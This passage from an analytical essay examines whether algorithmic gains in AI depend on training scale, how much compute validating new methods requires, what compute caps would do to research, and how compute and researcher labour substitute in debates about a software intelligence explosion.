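Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar view earlier, mainly from published results. They sorted well-known improvements by whether they help at every scale or mostly at large ones, and their estimates suggest that the largest gains need scale. They classed the Transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, with estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold and 7- to 11-fold. They classed layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, as compute-independent, with gains of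 about 1.7-fold each.

Some of these estimates are rough. The 11-fold figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways and were trained on different chips. Sanderson and colleagues consider a 7-fold figure more reliable, which comes from a comparison with equal compute per step.

They also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, and measured how quickly each variant reached the loss of the plain model. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

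| Technique | Group | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

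Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their two groups, since the compute-dependent techniques harmed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. But neither technique gave a clear benefit at either size, and a rise from 0.52 to 0.96 doesn't show that the gain keeps rising. The results also seem to contain an error. At the larger size, both techniques gave a lower final loss than the plain model, so by the paper's definition the gain should be at least 1.

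The supposedly independent techniques also changed with scale, and together were worth half as much in the larger model. This counts against classing them as independent, since that group is defined by gains that hold steady, but the drop could be noise or a result of stopping every run after the same number of steps. Data filtering may also help small models most. Forethought cites a study in which not filtering at all is best once there is enough compute.

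Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the experiments cover far too few cases to support the conclusion. In the version he read, multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent technique that Sanderson and colleagues had tested. It is a poor test case, because its purpose is to save memory when a finished model generates text, and the experiment measured training loss. The paper's current version adds sparse attention but still omits the Transformer and mixture of experts, which matter most to the argument. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale therefore comes much more from Gundlach and colleagues' runs than from Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

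### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses every parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore hold many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design and counted it as a constant twofold gain, based on earlier studies.

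Mixture-of-experts designs may be worth considerably more at larger scale. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the advantage over dense models rises as a power of training compute, and rises further when the model uses a smaller share of its experts at a time. For a design that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts at a time, they predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP.

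They checked the prediction by training two larger models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. By the usual 6 × N × D rule, counting only active parameters, it took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, tens of thousands of times more than the largest runs of Gundlach and colleagues. But a single pair of models can confirm the size of the gain at only one scale, so the claim that the gain keeps growing still depends on the fitted curve.

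Other estimates of the gain differ. Forethought cites a second study that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP, and finds that the gain also rises with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach's paper, uses another set of equal-compute comparisons to derive lower gains of 3-fold when one expert in eight is active and 6-fold when one in 32 is. The commenter adds that mixtures need more text per active parameter than dense models do, so a study that uses the same ratio of text to active parameters for both will understate the gain.

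The commenter's figures vary with how sparingly the model uses its experts, which is separate from compute. If developers choose sparser designs as they scale up, the gain will rise over time even if it is constant for any one design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also finds conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged.

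On balance, the direct measurements suggest that the gain from better algorithms grows with scale, but they don't settle how fast. This strengthens Gundlach and colleagues' main claim but undermines their example of zero progress, because if the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense Transformers grows with compute, then progress measured against dense Transformers is also positive.

### Reinforcement learning

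There is much less evidence for reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more training compute would, but at a higher cost per answer. Nobody has published a curve showing how this gain changes with model size.

There is good reason to expect some dependence on scale, because the method reinforces successful attempts and the model can't learn until it sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will get about six successes in a batch of 64, while one that solves it once in 100,000 attempts will almost always get none. Forethought also points to studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones, though it considers this evidence suggestive and far from conclusive.

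Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. This is evidence that some improvements are worth more in longer reinforcement-learning runs. It doesn't show whether they are worth more in models with more initial training, and a compute cap might apply differently to initial training and reinforcement learning.

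A clean experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes last, after several other stages that also affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on problems unlike those in training, and Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure that. I think the gains from reinforcement learning likely depend somewhat on scale, but any number I gave would be a guess.

### How far can the curves be trusted?

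The largest runs of Gundlach and colleagues used roughly 10^17 FLOP, but their total is for runs about 100,000 times larger. They have to extrapolate the LSTM's curve much further. To match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves suggest an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP, about 100 million times as much as any LSTM in the study used.

Over such distances, a small error in the slope has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction while keeping the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total across that range, so their dominance is a more robust finding than the size of the total.

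The curves seem more reliable when extrapolated over shorter distances. At 2017 compute levels, they imply that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the same switch, and Sanderson and colleagues' range of 20 to 50 comes from real translation systems. An advantage of tens of times at that scale seems fairly secure, but the 2023 figure, in the thousands, could easily be several times too high or too low.

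Poor tuning of the LSTM could also explain part of the difference. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In one of their checks, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, the same improvement takes about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap measured at a loss of 5.3.

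If the team overlooked a setting that would help LSTMs equally at every size, fixing it would narrow the gap with Transformers but not change the slopes. The argument about scale would fail only if better tuning helped large LSTMs much more than small ones. That is possible, because the team extrapolated the learning rate from short trial runs and used a single layer throughout. Two layers did worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested, but this doesn't show what would work best in a model a thousand times larger. The comparison could also be biased against Transformers, because the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which leaves little room for the Transformer's ability to relate distant words.

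Recent progress is harder to explain this way. Models kept improving while training compute grew slowly, but old improvements cannot become more valuable through larger runs if the runs stay about the same size. Epoch AI's Anson Ho prefers better data as the explanation, though better data might itself make the curve steeper.

Still, a method whose advantage grows with scale can help even when compute stays flat. A laboratory that already trains at 10^25 FLOP would get the method's full benefit at that scale as soon as it adopted it. Flat compute only rules out further gains from methods already in use. Some of the recent improvement, especially from reinforcement learning, could therefore come from applying new techniques at a scale that developers had already reached.

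Two large changes are also very few to base a forecast on. Some readers of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* conclude that algorithms would improve slowly without more compute, because all the other changes were small. Another reader replies that nobody knows what a third large change would do. Both views fit the data, which cover language-model training up to 2023 and cannot show how often such large changes occur.

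If a new design improved on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the developers with the most compute would benefit most. A developer with a thousand times more compute than another would get about seven times the advantage from it.

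## How much compute does it take to find a better algorithm?

Finding a better algorithm has often taken little compute. Showing that it still helps in a leading model takes much more, and companies rarely publish those tests, so published research understates the total compute needed for finding and testing improvements.

### From a small test to the final run

Sholto Douglas, who helped train Google's Gemini models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers have long lists of ideas to try and that thinking of more isn't the hard part. He said most of the work goes into testing ideas at different scales, understanding what went wrong, and deciding which ideas to pursue with incomplete information.

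To test an idea, a researcher usually starts by training two small models on the same data, one with the change and one without, and comparing their losses. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and fits a scaling law to each series to predict the loss at full size. The team then adds the change to its current best recipe to check that it still helps, because gains often shrink when changes are combined. Next, it does trial runs much closer to the final size, often called derisking runs, which Epoch AI counts as experiments. The company commits to the change for the final run only after these steps.

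One informal estimate is that the last trials before a final run must each use at least about a hundredth of that run's compute. This is a guess by an outside observer with no first-hand evidence. If it is right, a final run of 10^25 FLOP would need trials of at least 10^23 FLOP each. Eight H100s working at 25 per cent of their peak speed would take about 19 months to complete one trial of that size. Ten such trials would together use a tenth as much compute as the final run, and ten trials of 10^24 FLOP would use as much as the final run.

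Developers pay for large trials because small ones can mislead. Suppose a change has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 at 10^19 FLOP, but the gain shrinks by 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^20 FLOP the gain is 1.35, and a researcher could easily mistake the drop for noise. By 10^23 the gain has disappeared, and at 10^25 training with the change takes about 25 per cent more compute than training without it. A team planning a run of that final size would adopt the change if it tested only at a millionth of the scale, but would catch the problem if it also tested at a hundredth.

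Alex Paino also says that many ideas look good only at small scale, and Douglas says some changes that help small models can hurt large ones. Kaplan's advice on model size is a well-documented case of this. Small tests can also make a good idea look bad. A laboratory that can't run larger tests may drop an idea that helps only large models, and never learn of the mistake.

People disagree about how often this happens. Some observers think researchers make most improvements in small experiments and can predict fairly well from the curves how a big run will turn out. Douglas is less confident. He says the trends have held very well for some changes but not for others, so companies have to keep training big models while they do research. A team that works only at small sizes may gradually settle on methods that don't scale.

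Tests well below the largest current size can also be informative, because some improvements carry over to much larger models, even if developers have to check them again along the way. For example, developers still use the Transformer, although training runs have grown enormously since it was introduced in 2017.

### How companies divide their compute

If proving ideas is this expensive, experiments should take up most of a company's research compute. The available figures suggest that they do.

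| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | not disclosed |

The shares for the first three companies come from Denain and Wu, who estimated the cost of final runs from each model's size and assumed chip rental prices. The shares are rough, especially for MiniMax, because one model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 per cent of its total for final runs and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be at least 12.2 per cent, close to the other two companies' shares.

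The total for OpenAI is also uncertain. In another article, Epoch AI cites reports of $3 billion for "compute to train models" and a separate $1 billion for "research compute amortization". If the total is $4 billion, final runs took about 12 per cent of it, so the conclusion doesn't change.

MiniMax and Z.ai are behind the frontier. Denain and Wu expected such companies to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits this prediction but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. But both used more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) infers that companies can't avoid running experiments by copying others. Some of the compute not used for final runs went to artificial data and unreleased models rather than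 to testing ideas, but the amount still suggests that a developer who reads about an improvement has a lot of work to do before using it.

The newest figures are for Anthropic, which published its accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. A year earlier, the share was about half. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

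Anthropic doesn't report spending on final training runs separately from experiments, so we can't confirm from its accounts that final runs take only a small share of its compute spending. Estimates of that spending for 2025 also conflict. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimates $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models for customers, a total of $6.8 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion, from the prospectus. That figure also includes infrastructure and may be based on a broader definition of compute costs.

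OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The estimate of how OpenAI divides research compute between experiments and final training runs is still for 2024, when its whole research budget was a tenth of the 2026 figure.

### Barnett's count of 36 innovations

The compute behind published innovations seems very small compared with these budgets. Barnett made the first systematic count, using two open models whose developers described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The list covers 36 innovations that the developers used in these models or the earlier versions they built on, including changes to model design, data and the training process, and software for training on many chips. Choosing only innovations that developers adopted leaves out papers that are widely cited but not used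 in practice.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett calculated the hardware capacity from the number and type of chips. Some figures came from correspondence with the researchers, and others are missing because the papers had too little detail.

| Innovation | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
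|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| FP8-LM (training with less precise numbers) | 2023 | 1.08 × 10^23 | 15,824 |
| Multi-token prediction (predicting several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | unknown |

Nine of the 36 used almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Since the result is mathematically identical, nobody has to train a whole model to check it, though some of these methods, like ZeRO, need a large cluster.

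Among the rest, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

Barnett then estimated that a cap on operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on hardware equal to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

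The growth rates weaken this conclusion for the future. If they continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and 10^24 FLOP if innovations that need almost no operations are excluded. Barnett thinks caps at these levels, which are 10 to 100 times lower than the resources used to train leading models in 2025, might slow progress.

### What the count leaves out

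The "about half" figure combines older innovations that took little compute with newer ones that took much more. All eight entries from 2024 used more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than GPT-2 took to train, so the first cap would have ruled out all eight. Of the roughly twenty innovations it would have allowed, nine used almost no compute.

The hardware result has a similar weakness. Only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, and none of these is from 2024. Eight H100s could have run the 2024 experiments, but at 25 per cent of peak speed the median entry would have taken about two years and the largest about six. Under a monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP, one of Barnett's examples, the median entry would have taken about ten years.

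Published papers also leave out most of the work. Barnett points out that they rarely include failed experiments or early exploration, so the figures are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The 36 totals add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of a single run at the 10^25 threshold. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute outside final runs. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed, that would buy roughly 10^27 FLOP, several hundred times the total for all 36 innovations. Much of that money went on work other than finding better algorithms, and OpenAI might have needed far less compute to get the same results. Even so, the published totals shouldn't be used as estimates of the compute that a research programme needs.

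The compute used to validate an idea later is also missing. Two ideas appear twice in Barnett's list, once for the original research and once for DeepSeek's work on them. The first is fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to fill a gap in a text. The original experiments took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to validate the idea two years later. The second is multi-token prediction, where DeepSeek's work took nearly half as much compute as the original. These are only two cases, but in both DeepSeek used an amount of compute comparable to the original research, even though the original results were already published.

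The count gives every innovation equal weight, although some are far more valuable than others. The Chinchilla scaling laws took about 2,600 times as many operations to develop as the Transformer, yet the Transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Losing half the innovations could therefore remove almost none of the gain or almost all of it, depending on which half is lost. Barnett suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain.

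The list also leaves out closed laboratories and everything after initial training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that organisations with plenty of compute, mainly OpenAI and Google, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. This could mean large discoveries need a lot of compute, but these companies can also pay for the best researchers.

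### How researchers would adapt to a cap

Several considerations support Barnett's conclusion. Most researchers in the sample had no reason to limit their compute use. Those with more hardware tended to use more operations, which suggests that the totals partly reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. If compute were capped, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Good judgement about what to test could also reduce the number of experiments they need.

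Researchers working under a cap would also look for different things. Ten of the 23 innovations with a hardware figure needed more capacity than eight H100s provide, and nine of those ten are techniques for training very large models or spreading the work over many chips. Someone with only eight chips would have little use for most of them, so counting them as progress lost to the cap overstates the harm to people working under it.

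If ideas need testing at about a hundredth of the size of the final run, a developer limited to runs of 10^25 FLOP needs trials of only 10^23 FLOP. A cap on single runs would not limit the number of these trials, so it should do little to stop the search for improvements that work below the cap. The developer could even use trials at 10^25 FLOP to test changes for a future run of 10^27 FLOP. A budget for total operations would restrict this research much more, because even failed trials would count against it.

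Barnett's inference is therefore reasonable for moderately sized models. It is much weaker for the largest ones, where each test takes a lot of compute and, from the recent record, the amount appears to be rising. Researchers can find ways to run fewer large trials, but they can't always replace a large trial with a small one.

### A cheap discovery that needed large runs

The Transformer shows why counting discoveries isn't enough to determine how much a cap would slow progress. If chips run at 25 per cent of peak speed, the original experiments would have taken eight Nvidia P100s about three weeks, and a single H100 could repeat them all in about two days. They would use 4 per cent of a monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP. None of the caps discussed here would have prevented the published experiments, but nobody knows how much unpublished work came before them.

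Barnett's method correctly counts the Transformer as an innovation that a cap on training runs at the level of GPT-2 would have allowed. But the cap would still have held back most of the Transformer's benefit, because its advantage over the LSTM grows so much with scale. Developers might also have been slower to abandon the LSTM, since part of the reason to switch was how well the Transformer did in larger models.

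A cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled out the experiments that led to the Chinchilla correction, at least as the researchers ran them, because they took about 10^23 FLOP. But developers who could train only small models would have lost much less by continuing to follow Kaplan's advice. If the cap had later ended, they could have used the Transformer in large runs straight away, but somebody would still have had to discover the Chinchilla correction.

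## Can more or better researchers make up for less compute?

A laboratory that loses compute can hire more researchers to plan each experiment more carefully, or better ones who can reject bad ideas before using any compute to test them. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in research, and estimates of it range from about zero to well above 1.

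### A formula for research effort

Let K be the compute available for research and L the amount of research labour, and set both to 1 today. Economists often combine two such inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES function. If both inputs have equal weight, research effort F is

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches 1, effort becomes the square root of K × L, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. As σ approaches 0, effort becomes the smaller of K and L.

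Suppose a limit cuts research compute to a fifth of its present level, and the laboratory responds by increasing its labour a hundredfold.

| Elasticity σ | Effort after the cut | Effort with 100 times the labour | Labour needed to undo the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 0.20 | 0.20 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 5 times |
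| 2 | 0.52 | 27 | 2.4 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never exceed twice the available compute, with both measured relative to today's levels. A laboratory left with a fifth of its compute therefore can't exceed 40% of today's effort, however many researchers it has. Every elasticity below 1 has such a ceiling, and it rises steeply as elasticity increases. With today's compute, the ceiling is 2 times today's effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 5 times at 0.7, 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91. Undoing a fivefold cut in compute would take eleven times as many researchers at 0.83, while at 0.7 even unlimited researchers would only just undo it.

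Research effort is also not the same as progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect the two with

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of algorithms, Ȧ is how much it improves per unit of time, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, halving research effort slows progress by about 30 per cent. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find.

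### Two estimates from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in relative prices, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to keep costs down uses more compute per researcher. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of researchers doubles. If σ is close to 0, the amount hardly changes.

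With compute measured in the ordinary way, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily substitute for each other. Useful experiments probably have to grow as the leading models grow, so in a second version they defined K as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and near-frontier experiments look like perfect complements. With the larger of the two standard errors they report, 0.42, the estimate is also consistent with values up to about 0.7.

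The two results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of an operation fell steeply, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. If laboratories spent a growing share on compute even as it became more expensive in this sense, that suggests compute and researchers are complements.

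The second result is fragile because laboratories don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how laboratories respond to having more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

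The method uses only changes, so a ratio that was wrong by the same factor everywhere would not affect the estimates. This matters because Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute outside its final training runs as in them, rather than a third as much. But the estimates are wrong if the ratio changed over the decade, and it probably did as small research groups became large companies with products to train.

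The assumption also affects the comparison between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu try to explain research compute per employee, and in the second version they add training compute as an explanatory variable. But they calculated research compute as a third of training compute, so the added variable accounts for the whole numerator and leaves only headcount to explain. They point out that if the first version was right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed its estimate. Their assumption, though, would produce much of that change even if the first version was right.

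The first estimate isn't much more reliable. In practice it measures how training compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper, but laboratories had many other reasons to train larger models. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages are estimates based on job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

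Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, although this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

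### What the elasticity implies for self-improving AI

Most of this work is about whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. If AI systems could replace human researchers, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. A runaway version of this loop is called a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, the loop runs away when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. A runaway then requires φ alone to be greater than 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. They find that fairly implausible.

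One objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If tests and AI researchers each need half as much compute as before, a laboratory can run twice as many of both. Neither input then limits the other, so φ + λ > 1 is enough even if they are complements. This doesn't work in the near-frontier version, because better algorithms improve research runs and training runs equally and leave their ratio unchanged. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

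In the near-frontier version, a fivefold cut to all of a laboratory's compute, including training, leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged, so research effort doesn't fall. A cap on single training runs would increase that number. Limiting everyone's compute therefore wouldn't necessarily slow the search for ideas, even if labour and near-frontier experiments are strict complements. However, researchers would be improving smaller models than before, and might miss ideas that only help large ones.

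### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI has argued that limited compute would stop a software intelligence explosion early. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, but pointed out that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. It cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI thought that an elasticity this low would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

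Tom Davidson quotes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and uses it to calculate how much faster algorithms could improve, at most, if a laboratory had unlimited research labour but only today's compute. The CES formula with equal weights gives these limits.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|---|
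| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.4 (close to the manufacturing estimate) | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |

Davidson understands that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, so nearly all of them imply a low maximum. But he thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. An enormous number of brilliant researchers could get more from the same chips by running smaller experiments, stopping failures early, improving every layer of the software and having better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so he expects manufacturing estimates to overstate the bottleneck. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the low maximum instead.

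Davidson also doubts that the economic estimates apply at all. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. They also account for the number of workers but not their quality. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one, and their median answer was sixfold.

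Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Similarly, a cut in compute could hurt researchers most in the first months, while they still work in ways that suit abundant chips, and less once they have adapted.

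Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that researchers need near-frontier experiments. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that are ever smaller fractions of the largest run. Second, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were a bottleneck, but that it didn't.

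If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, growing training runs could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas, which would weaken the second answer.

Finally, Davidson points out that a compute bottleneck stops progress only if it affects every way of improving AI, including better experiments, better data and better software around a finished model. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would hold back an intelligence explosion only in its later stages. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

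Values of ρ within his range give noticeably different results even before that point. A thousand times more labour raises effort 32-fold if ρ is 0, but only about 10-fold if it is −0.2. The choice of ρ matters less for a moderate cut in compute. Across his range, making up for a fivefold cut takes between five and eleven times as much labour.

### Greenblatt's argument from history

Ryan Greenblatt thinks the case for a low elasticity fails for a more basic reason. The CES formula treats its two inputs alike, so if unlimited labour can speed up research only sixfold, unlimited compute can't do better. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while the labour working on frontier AI grew by three or perhaps four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a hard limit long ago.

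Suppose that the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 applies to AI research, and that compute and labour mattered equally in 2012. After the growth Greenblatt describes, compute would be so plentiful relative to labour that doubling it would raise research effort by only about 1 per cent. Companies would have little reason to buy more, and compute should take up a shrinking share of their budgets as chips get cheaper. Contrary to these predictions, companies spend billions on research compute and want more.

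If instead the two inputs matter equally today, extra researchers would have been nearly worthless in 2012. But Greenblatt thinks more labour would have produced serious returns even with a hundredth of today's compute. The remaining possibility is that the two inputs happened to become equally important just when people started asking about the balance between them, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

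Davidson found this convincing as an argument against the simple version of the formula, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But he thinks it doesn't refute the near-frontier version. The number of experiments at, say, 1 per cent of the size of the largest run has probably stayed level or fallen slightly. Labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold, or only tenfold after allowing for duplication and less able recruits. A ρ of −0.4 is compatible with those changes, and would mean that compute has become a tighter constraint but extra researchers still help. It would also explain why companies spend so much on compute, since they need ever more of it just to keep the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

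Greenblatt also imagines a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He guesses that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd if the benefits of better and faster researchers stopped exactly at OpenAI's current level, so a company with much better staff should progress about ten times faster than OpenAI.

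Davidson thinks this is probably the best argument against the near-frontier version. That version implies that more compute would be worthless to the slow company, because its staff could not keep up with the experiments it already had enough compute to run. That seems unlikely, as they could still use the extra chips to search automatically through many designs or run every test at a larger size. But he doesn't think the argument is decisive. Experiments also take time, and if each has to wait for the result of the last, even brilliant researchers with plenty of chips are limited by how long each experiment takes.

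This exchange makes an elasticity far below 1 hard to defend for raw compute. It doesn't rule out a one-sided limit, in which more compute always helps but more labour eventually stops helping. Greenblatt finds such a limit somewhat plausible but doubts it is as low as tenfold.

### How much would a fivefold cut slow research?

Forecasters of AI progress have made more direct estimates. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that cutting compute to a fifth would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same. Greenblatt was replying to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an article about Sanderson and colleagues' results. Based on interviews and surveys, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes in its model that ten times more experiment compute produces about 2.5 times as much research effort.

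These two figures are nearly the same estimate. If research speed varies as compute raised to some power, the power is

log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 for Greenblatt, and log 2.5 / log 10 = 0.40 for the AI Futures Project.

The second figure implies that a fivefold cut would slow research by a factor of 1.9. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greenblatt compared his guess with survey results from the same forecasters.

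Company budgets provide a partial check. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, each input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent increase in that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests that compute matters roughly twice as much as labour. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hundred times as many people writing code would only double research effort, or perhaps triple it if the extra staff also did other research work. That is an exponent of 0.15 to 0.24 for labour, against 0.40 for compute, which is a similar balance.

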